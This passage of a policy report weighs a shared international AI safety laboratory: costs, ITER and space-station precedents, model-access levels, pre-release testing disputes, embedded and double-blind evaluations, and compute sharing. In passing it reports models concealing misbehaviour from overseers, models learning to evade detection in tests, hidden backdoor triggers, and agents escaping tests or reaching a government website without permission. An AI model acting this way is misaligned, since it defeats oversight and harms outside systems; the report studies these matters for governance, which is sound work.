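| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the chips 80% busy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | Lump sum | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion |

(The energy assumptions actually give about €0.9 billion, but this hardly changes the total.) Each superchip contains two accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, so the plan would buy about 400,000 accelerators. Each would cost €32,500 for the chips alone, or about €61,000 with the connections and buildings.

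The European institution's planned budget of €30–35 billion over three years is $11.5–13.4 billion a year, assuming $1.15 to the euro. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), so the institution would spend about 6% as much per year. Alphabet's spending in the third quarter alone, $51.4 billion, was more than the institution's three-year budget.

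The gap has also grown. When the Centre for Future Generations wrote its report, Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter, and the plan's yearly cost was about 16% of Microsoft's spending at that annual rate. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives Microsoft's latest guidance as $170 billion for the year, which lowers the share to about 7%. The comparison makes the plan look a little worse than it is, because both companies also buy chips to serve customers, while a research institution could use nearly all of its chips for research. But the institution would still have to replace its chips and their connections, which would cost about €4.5 billion a year based on the average chip life of four years given by Petropoulos and colleagues.

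A laboratory that didn't try to match Alphabet could be much smaller. If each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, all 400,000 could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. A cluster of 10,000 would take 116 days and, at €61,000 per accelerator, would cost about €610 million to build. It could run two or three experiments of that size each year, or many smaller ones. That is a lot of money for safety research, but a few governments could raise it.

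### ITER: one machine from seven members

Governments have shared the cost of much larger scientific projects, and ITER, a fusion reactor in southern France, shows what can go wrong. Its seven members are China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the others split the rest equally, according to the ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024).

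Most contributions are in kind. Each member has a domestic agency that orders components, mainly from its own industry, and delivers them to the site, according to EU Monitor. Members like this because their companies learn how to build fusion equipment and the money stays in their own economies. South Korea made four of the nine sectors of the reactor's steel vessel and Europe made the other five, according to Channel 24's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

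ITER was originally supposed to cost about $5 billion and start testing in 2020, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). By 2024 the budget had passed $22 billion, and the managers wanted about €5 billion more. These totals are uncertain because in-kind contributions make the cost hard to estimate, as IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* notes. According to a US audit reported by AIP, the estimated American contribution rose from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion by 2014.

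How late ITER is depends on the milestone. The 2016 schedule planned for the reactor to make its first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) in 2025, and the current one has research starting in 2034. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* counts this as a ten-year delay. The ITER Organization replies that the 2025 test would have been brief and of little scientific value, and that experiments with the real fusion fuel have slipped by only four years, from 2035 to 2039. That is a fair point about the science, but both delays are measured from the 2016 schedule, which had already replaced more optimistic ones.

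Reviewers have blamed ITER's problems on management as well as engineering. In 2013, outside assessors called ITER's leadership weak and said it lacked a sense of urgency. They also found that the central staff did not treat the domestic agencies' success as their own, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The governing council accepted all their recommendations, and DOE's *US Participation in the ITER Project* (2016) found that management had since improved substantially. The ITER Organization attributes the latest delay to the pandemic, components that nobody had built before, poor quality control and over-optimistic planning. Workers needed three years to repair the edges of the vessel's sectors, which must fit together to be welded.

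In-kind contributions slow a project down most when the parts have to fit together. Suppose each of the nine sectors has a 90% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. The chance that all nine arrive on time is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Nobody can close the ring until the last one arrives, and the central organisation can't simply switch to a faster supplier, because the member pays the supplier.

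ITER has recently done better. In July 2026 its engineers installed the sixth of nine vessel modules almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed in late November. So shared construction can work, but the members took many years to learn how.

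### The International Space Station: separate modules

The American, Russian, European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies divided the International Space Station mostly by module, and each looks after the parts it built or paid for. Canada, for example, supplied a robotic arm and gets 2.3% of the research time outside the Russian part of the station. The European Space Agency has put the total cost at about €100 billion over roughly three decades.

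This arrangement also caused delays. Russia's main living module reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late, because the Russian government was short of money. The first long-term crew couldn't move in without it, and NASA paid for a backup module that it never launched. But once the main modules were in place, the partners could add laboratories one at a time. When Europe's laboratory was late, astronauts kept working in the American one.

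The station has also kept operating through severe political conflict. Russian capsules carried the crews after the loss of the American shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and they were the only way for astronauts to reach the station from 2011 to 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russians and Americans kept flying in each other's spacecraft. One reason is that neither country could easily run the station alone. The Russian part has the main engines that keep the station in orbit, while American solar panels supply most of the power.

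A shared AI facility would probably not bind its members in this way. Because chips are general-purpose, a country that contributed some could take them back and use them for something else, and a country with its own frontier developers would lose little by leaving. That flexibility could also make an AI facility faster to start, because a government that already owns chips could offer time on them within a month. If five countries each lent a cluster, each cluster could run its own experiment, and a delay at one would not hold up the others. The Network's joint exercises already divide work this way, since each member can run the checks in its own languages at home.

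Training one very large model across all five clusters would run into the same problem as ITER, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly and the slowest site would hold up the rest. That kind of experiment needs one site, or a few sites with very fast links.

### How long until the first result

The dates below run from a serious official or public proposal to the first scientific output. The starting points are debatable, as people had suggested an IPCC for AI years before the UN took up the idea. But the differences between the timelines are far larger than any reasonable correction to the starting points.

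| Body | Proposal | First result | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | Louis de Broglie's appeal, December 1949 | Observation of a rare particle decay, 1958 | Nearly 9 years |
| ITER | Soviet–American summit in Geneva, November 1985 | Research due to start in 2034 | About 49 years, if the schedule holds |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Final report of a UN advisory group, September 2024 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | About 21 months |
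| UK AI Security Institute | Government announces its forerunner, a taskforce, April 2023 | Published tests of five models, May 2024 | About 13 months |

The British institute is the only one of the four that produced new findings in less than two years, since the UN panel only reviews research. It could work that quickly because it started inside an existing government department, had £100 million, and tested models that companies had already built.

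If the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every seven months, the slower of the UN panel's two rates, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 in the time it took to set up the British institute, 8 in the time it took to set up the UN panel, and more than 30,000 in the time it took to set up CERN. The last figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that CERN's timetable is far too slow for an AI laboratory.

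CERN's founders could wait nine years because the particles they wanted to study would not change in the meantime. Fusion physics won't change before 2034 either, although BNN Bloomberg notes that private companies with smaller reactors may succeed before ITER does. An AI laboratory designed in 2027 around that year's most pressing experiment might open after a developer had already done the experiment, or after new models had begun to fail in some other way. General-purpose computers and a secure building would stay useful for longer than a fixed research programme.

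Some of the delay is avoidable. Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty organisation like CERN as too slow and point to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership. EuroHPC's legal body was operating ten months after it was proposed, but its first supercomputers didn't open until 2021, about three years after the proposal. Companies can build much faster when they have a site, power and money. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. Governments could rent part of a similar data centre and start the first experiments while they were still negotiating the convention.

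## Who would control access to models, data and computing power?

A government can rent chips within weeks, but no company will rent it the weights of a frontier model, so a shared facility would depend on developers for much of what its researchers wanted to study. Events in the autumn of 2026 also showed that a developer's home government can decide which foreigners may test the developer's models.

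### What each level of access allows

Model access ranges from what any paying customer has to what only a developer's own researchers normally have.

| Access | Research it permits | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Ordinary tests of skills and behaviour; looking for prompts that get around safeguards | The abilities of a model that may not be public yet |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Finding out the worst the model could do, and how much the safeguards help | A model that will assist with crimes |
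| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) | Bringing out abilities that prompts alone miss; checking how easily someone could train the safeguards away | Recipes for making the model dangerous |
| Internal activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) | Looking for signs of deception or hidden knowledge | Details of the model's design |
| Full weights | Almost any experiment on the finished model, for as long as the researcher likes | The whole model, in a copy that the developer can't recall |
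| Training data and records | Tracing where a behaviour came from; checking the developer's own tests and monitoring | Trade secrets, and a list of known weaknesses |

Researchers call access limited to queries "black-box", full access to a model's workings "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". The EU's code of practice calls for AI developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest that the level of access should depend on how much the model has changed. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update. A big jump in ability would warrant grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning, and a step-change would warrant white-box access.

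Deeper access can save a tester a lot of work. Suppose a model outputs "yes" once in 10,000 tries when a user asks for help hiding a theft. A tester who can only send the question needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes" (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the developer also shows the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, the tester can see the 0.01% on the first try.

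Those probabilities can also reveal a model's width, which developers often keep secret. A model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible tokens from only 8,000 internal numbers, so its lists of scores can vary in only 8,000 independent directions. Someone who collects enough of the lists can count the directions to find the width.

Some flaws can't feasibly be found through queries alone. If someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain three-token phrase, a tester would have 10¹⁵ possible phrases to try. Charnock and colleagues point out that such hidden triggers remain very hard to find from outside even if the tester has the full training data, so one form of access can't simply replace another.

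Testers can have deep access without receiving a copy of the weights if they work through a special interface to the developer's servers or at its offices. The developer then keeps the only copy, but it can also end the work at any time.

Records matter most when a model might be hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI had reported incidents in which a model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, said that if later models misbehaved less in tests, it would worry that they had only learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing before release can't show whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

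Testers also need time. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outsiders often get much less. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates that companies and testers have published. Britain's institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with less than about three weeks can rarely design new tests or rerun ones that failed. But during a longer testing period, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the testers saw.

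### Who had access in late 2026

By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, but MeriTalk reports that the institute later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

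In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that could give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before its release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) stresses that the framework is voluntary.

Britain also relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the leading companies' models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

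Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy predated the dispute, and British officials had been either exempt from it or unaware of it.

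The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change for weeks, and he partly credited a meeting of AI developers that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

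An international body would start from a weaker position than Britain, which needed permission from both the companies and the White House despite being a close US ally with a respected testing institute and considerable diplomatic influence. The body would need the same permissions, and some of its members might be countries that Washington trusts much less.

### Evaluators inside the companies

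While governments argued about early access, several chief executives said that they wanted outside evaluators to work inside their companies. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies for at least the following:

1. Evaluators are independent. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on what they find.
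2. Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they may say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods and findings and can go straight to the company's board. The company may redact only for limited reasons, such as security or customers' privacy, and only within a set time.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering results, and the evaluators' funding would survive a quarrel.
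5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they stand to gain if companies agree to it. But the conditions would make the work harder to sell, since a company that wants a favourable report can hire cheaper consultants.

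OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get copies of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This goes far beyond querying a model. METR, for example, will examine how OpenAI monitors its largest reinforcement learning run. The deals seem to meet the condition about having several organisations, and they partly meet the one about access. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit, because OpenAI has described its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

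An international body could help most with the fourth condition. If governments paid embedded evaluators from a common fund, a developer could still remove them, but they wouldn't lose their funding. The body could also rotate evaluators between companies so that none depended on one company's goodwill for years. A company might object that evaluators who have seen a rival's training methods can't forget them. Accounting firms deal with a similar problem by assigning separate teams to competing clients, but this works less well in a field with so few experts.

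### What a body could offer in return

A developer that opens its models to an international body takes on extra work and some risk of a leak, so it will want something in return. The most obvious benefit is a test result that many governments accept. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI supports a network of national institutions that would establish shared methods and "recognize trusted evidence". This suggests that OpenAI would value fewer separate tests, though it would presumably also want a say in the methods.

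An international body could also lower the risk of exposing confidential material during evaluations. In the past, either the tester gave the developer its questions and risked spoiling them, or the developer gave the tester its model weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation works properly only if both sides can keep their secrets.

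In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners showed a way to do this with a commercial model, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe. The test ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into:

1. The two sides agree on the code that will run the test.
2. The hardware produces cryptographic proof that the enclave is running that code.
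3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the evaluator decrypts and grades the answers.

Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The non-profit AVERI used unreleased questions from an industry consortium, and Singapore's national institute used its own. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The pilot therefore showed that the method works without giving the public any information about the model.

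The method also has practical limits. Flash-Lite is a small model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Because both sides must approve the code, a tester can't easily try a new idea partway through. The pilot also ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the proof from the hardware. An enclave in an international body's data centre might reassure testers more but would probably worry the developer.

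The developer's home government wants to learn about dangerous abilities before foreigners do, and it may not want an ally to find a weakness that its own agencies are using. A body could offer to wait until the home government has finished testing, up to a fixed limit such as the 30 days in Trump's order. It could also run the most sensitive tests in the United States, with staff whom American officials have vetted. In return, it could supply incident reports from other countries and specialists in languages and local crimes that the American institute doesn't cover.

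The easiest arrangement for Washington to accept would give the body no direct access to the model. Its members would write the tests, and the American institute would run them and send back the results. But the members would then depend on the Americans to run each test as intended, to repeat it when the members had doubts, and to keep doing so after the next election.

### Who designs a test and who runs it

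National institutes have already divided their joint work along these lines, and some write material for tests that others run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how this works and what the institutes with less control lose.

They distinguish two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what evaluators test and how, including what counts as harm, how to score it and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An evaluator has it if it controls these resources for as long as its funding lasts and the provider can't withdraw them at will. By this definition, a foundation's grant gives an evaluator infrastructure authority, but free credits from a cloud company only partly do.

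An institute that helps design a test might have the authority to set the rules for the whole test, or it might only contribute tasks and languages under someone else's rules. A list of co-authors doesn't show which of these a contributor did.

Adan and colleagues first applied the distinction to 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings between 2022 and 2025. African teams that designed the work but did not control the resources were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

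Individual cases show that money is not always the obstacle. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran a highly independent study of speech recognition with about 20 hours of chip time, which would cost $60 at $3 an hour. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals could probably have found such a card, but they lacked the specialists and the authority to run the study themselves.

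#### Ten institutes in three exercises

Adan and colleagues examined the three joint testing exercises of the Network of national institutes to find out whether this pattern is limited to poor countries. From the published reports, they recorded whether each member led each exercise, whether it designed anything new, and whether it ran models. The findings rest on 22 records, out of a possible 30 for ten members and three exercises. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and seven records are blank because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

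| Institute (and number of exercises with a recorded role) | Ran models in | Led all or part of | Led or designed something new in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (three each) | All three | All three | All three |
| Japan and the United States (two each) | One each | One each | One each |
| Australia (two) | Both | Neither | Both |
| France (two) | One | Neither | Both |
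| South Korea (two) | One | Neither | One |
| EU AI Office (two) | One | Neither | Neither |
| Kenya (two) | Neither | Neither | One |
| Canada (two) | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In eight of the 22 records, an institute led all or part of an exercise, and it ran models every time. Institutes ran models in only five of the other 14 records. The lead institutes also set the rules and built the tools for analysing the results.

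Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In February 2025, its staff checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July, they wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and built the simulated tools for them. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four non-leading members that designed something substantial for the July exercise, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

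Kenyan staff were also well placed to notice how unreliable the AI judges were in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused this problem. It also affected Telugu and Hindi, and the Network has no Indian member.

Canada also has no record of running models, although it is a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Its staff translated and checked material in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests. Canada may have preferred this work, and Kenya may have too.

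Published reports can't settle that question. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that an institute ran nothing. Interviewing the participants would be the obvious way to find out, and Adan and colleagues plan to do so.

Much of the pattern also has an innocent explanation. If Singapore has a platform that works, it would be wasteful for nine other institutes to build their own. This division of work does harm only if Kenya wants to run its fraud tasks on next year's models and can't. Running ten tasks once on a new model might cost $20, at about $2 an attempt. Kenya would need the software, the right to reuse the tasks and an account with the developer far more than a supercomputer.

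#### Conditions for a fairer exercise

Adan and colleagues turn their findings into conditions that anyone can check against an exercise's published record.

| What each participant should have | Kenya in July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| The lead on at least one type of harm or set of tasks, including the scoring | Partly: wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Its own access to models and compute | No record of it |
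| Written terms that last for several years | None reported |
| Tasks that match local risks, and AI judges that someone has checked in each language | Partly: local fraud tasks, but unreliable judges in Kiswahili |
| The right to publish separately and to keep using the tasks and tools | Partly: co-authorship, but no documented right of reuse |

The first condition could make results harder to compare, because ten lead countries might use ten different scoring methods. This is manageable if each country leads on a different subject and the others follow its rules for that subject. For example, Kenya could lead on mobile-money fraud and France on another subject.

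Direct access is harder to arrange, because a developer won't want to negotiate with ten institutes and secure ten connections. An international body could sign one agreement on behalf of all its members. Each member could then run its own tests on the developer's servers, under a contract that the developer couldn't end just because it disliked a result.

### A rule for releasing data within a day

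Members who run their own tests still have to decide who sees the results and when. The best-known precedent from another science is the policy geneticists adopted for the Human Genome Project, which read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA between 1990 and 2003.

In 1996, the leaders of the main laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post any assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours. They would not wait to publish a paper or file for a patent. The rule held because a few funders, chiefly the US government and Britain's Wellcome Trust, paid for most of the work and made release a condition of their grants. Posting was also nearly automatic, since nobody had to decide whether a result was interesting or embarrassing, and laboratories could see which stretches others had already done.

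A private competitor, Celera, sold access to its own version of the genome and restricted what buyers could do with it. The economist Heidi Williams later found that genes under Celera's restrictions attracted about 20% to 30% less research and product development than comparable public ones.

A rule like this would suit test results on open models. When a test finished, the software could upload the score, the model version, the settings and the full logs. An institute couldn't drop a run that made its method look bad, and others would often find its mistakes within days. A body could require this of anyone who used its money or chips.

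Requiring researchers to publish their data and results as a condition of funding would be a bad rule for anything a criminal could use, such as the log of a successful attack on a hospital. Someone would have to screen results first. To keep screening from holding up publication, the body could publish each result after a week unless a reviewer had objected in writing. The rule would also make held-back test questions useless by revealing them, and it would not bind companies, because they don't need the body's money.

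The laboratories that produced the DNA data also complained that others could analyse it and publish first. In 2003, scientists and funders agreed that users should normally let the producers publish the first overall analysis. A small institute that spends months writing questions in Kiswahili might want the same courtesy.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Influenza researchers have a system for sharing materials whose owners want something in return. Since 1952, national laboratories have sent samples of flu viruses to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's experts use the samples to choose the strains for each season's vaccines. For decades, the countries that sent samples had no guaranteed share of the vaccines that companies made from them.

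Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. Its government objected that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

The framework uses standard contracts. Countries continue to share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a vaccine manufacturer that wants a sample must accept at least two commitments from a list. For instance, it might promise to donate at least 10% of its vaccine to WHO in a pandemic, or to reserve at least 10% for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, mostly to help countries prepare for pandemics.

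Secret test questions could replace the samples. For example, 12 institutes could each write 200 questions about local crimes in their own languages. A developer that wanted its model tested on all the questions would sign a standard contract and give every contributing institute a year of direct access to the model. The enclave method would keep the questions secret, and Kenya would be entitled to the account it needs.

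The weak point of this trade is bargaining power, because a developer can release a model without knowing how it handles fraud in Kiswahili, whereas a vaccine maker needs the virus. The trade would work only if the test result were valuable to the developer, for example because a dozen governments required one before buying the model for public services.

Incident reports may give governments more leverage over developers. An AI agent that breaks into an outside system leaves part of the evidence on the victim's computers, where the developer can't see it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* mentions one such case, in which an OpenAI agent reached information on an Australian government website without permission. Governments are also starting to collect reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says Britain plans to collect reports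 of serious incidents and near misses. The American AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents with their models.

A body could therefore let only those who file full reports read everyone else's. A developer would learn how other companies' agents had escaped, and a government would learn what to look for in its own logs. Members would have to agree on a minimum level of detail, or some would file vague reports and still read everyone else's.

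The influenza framework's contracts also leave a gap because they cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, and companies can now start work on a vaccine from a sequence they find online. An AI contract would have a similar gap if it covered only the text of the test questions and a developer could train its model on close imitations of them.

### Sharing computing time

Computing power is easier to share than models because chip time is largely interchangeable and lending it doesn't give away secrets. Scientists have two well-tested ways to divide it up.

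Physicists working on CERN's main collider use a grid of about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. Each experiment estimates what it will need for the following year. Independent referees check the estimate and often trim it, and then the countries' funding agencies pledge processors and storage. The pledges are not legally binding, but everyone can see who has fallen short. Each country pays for its own centres, so hardly any money crosses borders. A physicist in a country with a small centre can submit a job to the grid, and the software sends it to a centre with spare capacity. The experiment decides which jobs take priority, regardless of which country owns the machine.

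The EU's EuroHPC partnership ties computing time more closely to funding. The EU has paid up to half the cost of the partnership's largest machines and gets a matching share of their time, and the host country and its partners get the rest. Researchers apply for the EU's share. Reviewers rank large proposals on scientific merit, which can take months, but small trial projects get an answer much sooner. The time is free for open research, but applicants generally have to work in the EU or another participating country.

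The grid's way of setting priorities seems better for AI safety, because a Kenyan team with a good experiment shouldn't have to wait until Kenya owns a cluster. It would also be worth sorting projects by size, as EuroHPC does, because a researcher who wants 75 hours of chip time shouldn't have to spend three months applying for it.

Even a modest share of a cluster would support a lot of research. If five governments set aside a combined 1,000 chips, researchers would have nearly 8.8 million chip-hours a year, enough to train a model with 13 billion parameters from scratch about 600 times. The allocation would be far too small for frontier training, because a single run of 10²⁶ operations would use all of it for about eight years.

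An AI safety allocation would also need terms that physicists can do without:

- **Security.** A developer will not lend weights to a machine that hundreds of other users share. Part of the cluster would need separate storage, sealed enclaves and vetted operators.
- **Containment.** Agents under test need machines with no route to the internet, and staff who are awake when the test runs. OpenAI said after the 2026 breaches that it would review how it handles outside tests, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.
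- **Screening.** Reviewers would have to turn down projects whose main result would be a more capable model, which will often be a hard judgement.
- **A reserve.** If an agent escaped on a Tuesday, investigators would need chips that week. Keeping 5% of the allocation free would give them 50 chips at once.
- **Continuity.** Adan and colleagues looked at the credit and grant programmes that the African projects relied on, and none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. An evaluator that wants to test every new model needs a promise of several years.

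The promise also has to hold during a dispute with the country that owns the chips. A government that disliked a finding about one of its companies could cut off the team that made it, much as the White House cut off the British institute. If each team had a right to computing time in at least two countries and kept copies of its code and data in both, it could keep working in one if the other cut it off.

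## Can rival states do safety research together?

A team with computers in two countries is safest if the two governments are unlikely to cut off its access at the same time, but governments that distrust each other may not want a joint team. The most important case is the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers.

An AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can attack computers in any other. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, wherever it was developed. A research body made up of American allies might find a way to stop agents from concealing their mistakes, and Chinese developers could read about it. But the body would know little about how Chinese models fail, and Chinese developers might distrust a method they hadn't helped test.

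But joint research could make a rival's AI more capable or give away secrets. The risk depends on what the researchers do together. Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks for four areas of technical work.

### How joint research could backfire

Safety research can make AI systems more capable, sometimes indirectly. A method that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files doesn't make the agent smarter, but a company or an army may then trust it with work that people used to do.

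Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between advancing AI everywhere and helping a rival in particular. Suppose one country is eight months ahead of another. If a joint project moves both forward by two months, the gap stays the same, but any dangers from more capable models arrive two months sooner. If the follower gains three months and the leader gains one, the gap shrinks to six months. A government that cares only about its lead would accept the first outcome and reject the second, while one that mainly fears the technology might reject both.

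Joint work can also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers need to know the weak points of a country's power grid to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to it. Finally, a partner might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software or using shared chips to build a weapon.

Universities usually ask researchers to check a foreign partner's identity and military links, and to consult export-control lists. These checks are sensible, but they don't show whether a particular safety method would make a model more capable.

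### Four areas of work

The grid below gives the ratings from Bucknall and colleagues, with an example of each kind of work.

| Area and example | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: confirming how much compute a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
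| Protocols: agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: building a shared computing cluster | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: jointly testing a model's hacking skills | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a suitable area for rivals to research together because they can limit it to checking claims they have already made to each other. If a developer has declared a training run of 10²⁵ operations, a tool that confirms the figure doesn't reveal to a rival how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by allowing countries to fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

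Verification research still carries some risk. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see its security systems. A partner who helps write the checking software could hide a flaw that lets false declarations through. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols suit cooperation even better, because writing them means recording what everyone already knows and doesn't require access to a model. Countries sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese standards at the ITU as an example, but consider this kind of misuse the exception.

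Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. Researchers could run a safety experiment on a shared computing cluster one week and train a better hacking agent on it the next, although their partners would have some chance of noticing. Sharing testing software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, gives a rival much less capability.

Evaluators often try to find the most a model can do, and their methods can help developers get more out of their models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their systems. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a score to aim for. Testing whether a model invents facts about history raises few of these problems, so a single rating for all evaluations hides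 a lot of variation.

### What the ratings leave out

The ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "moderate" means a 2% chance of serious harm or a 20% chance. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have rated some areas differently. For example, it might worry more about foreign inspectors discovering which chips a data centre had obtained despite American export controls.

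Many of the low risk ratings also assume that the partners will avoid the riskiest subjects. For example, some verification research could uncover abilities that a model's developer didn't know about, but the risk is rated minimal because partners can leave such research out. A well-run project would do so, but some projects that governments call verification might not.

The paper deliberately does not study the benefits of each area, which is its biggest omission. Protocols are low-risk partly because writing them produces little new knowledge. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a protocol project has a benefit of 2 and a risk of 1, while a joint evaluation has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 4. Someone who looked only at risk would choose the protocol, even though the evaluation has six times the net benefit.

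The case for joint research is probably stronger for verification. If American engineers alone build a tool for checking data centres, Chinese officials will wonder what else it does. A tool that both sides have built and tried to break is more likely to be useful to both.

The analysis is less useful for planning a joint laboratory. The four areas do not include training methods or the study of model internals, which are two of the main subjects for such a laboratory. Spillover may well be worst in training methods.

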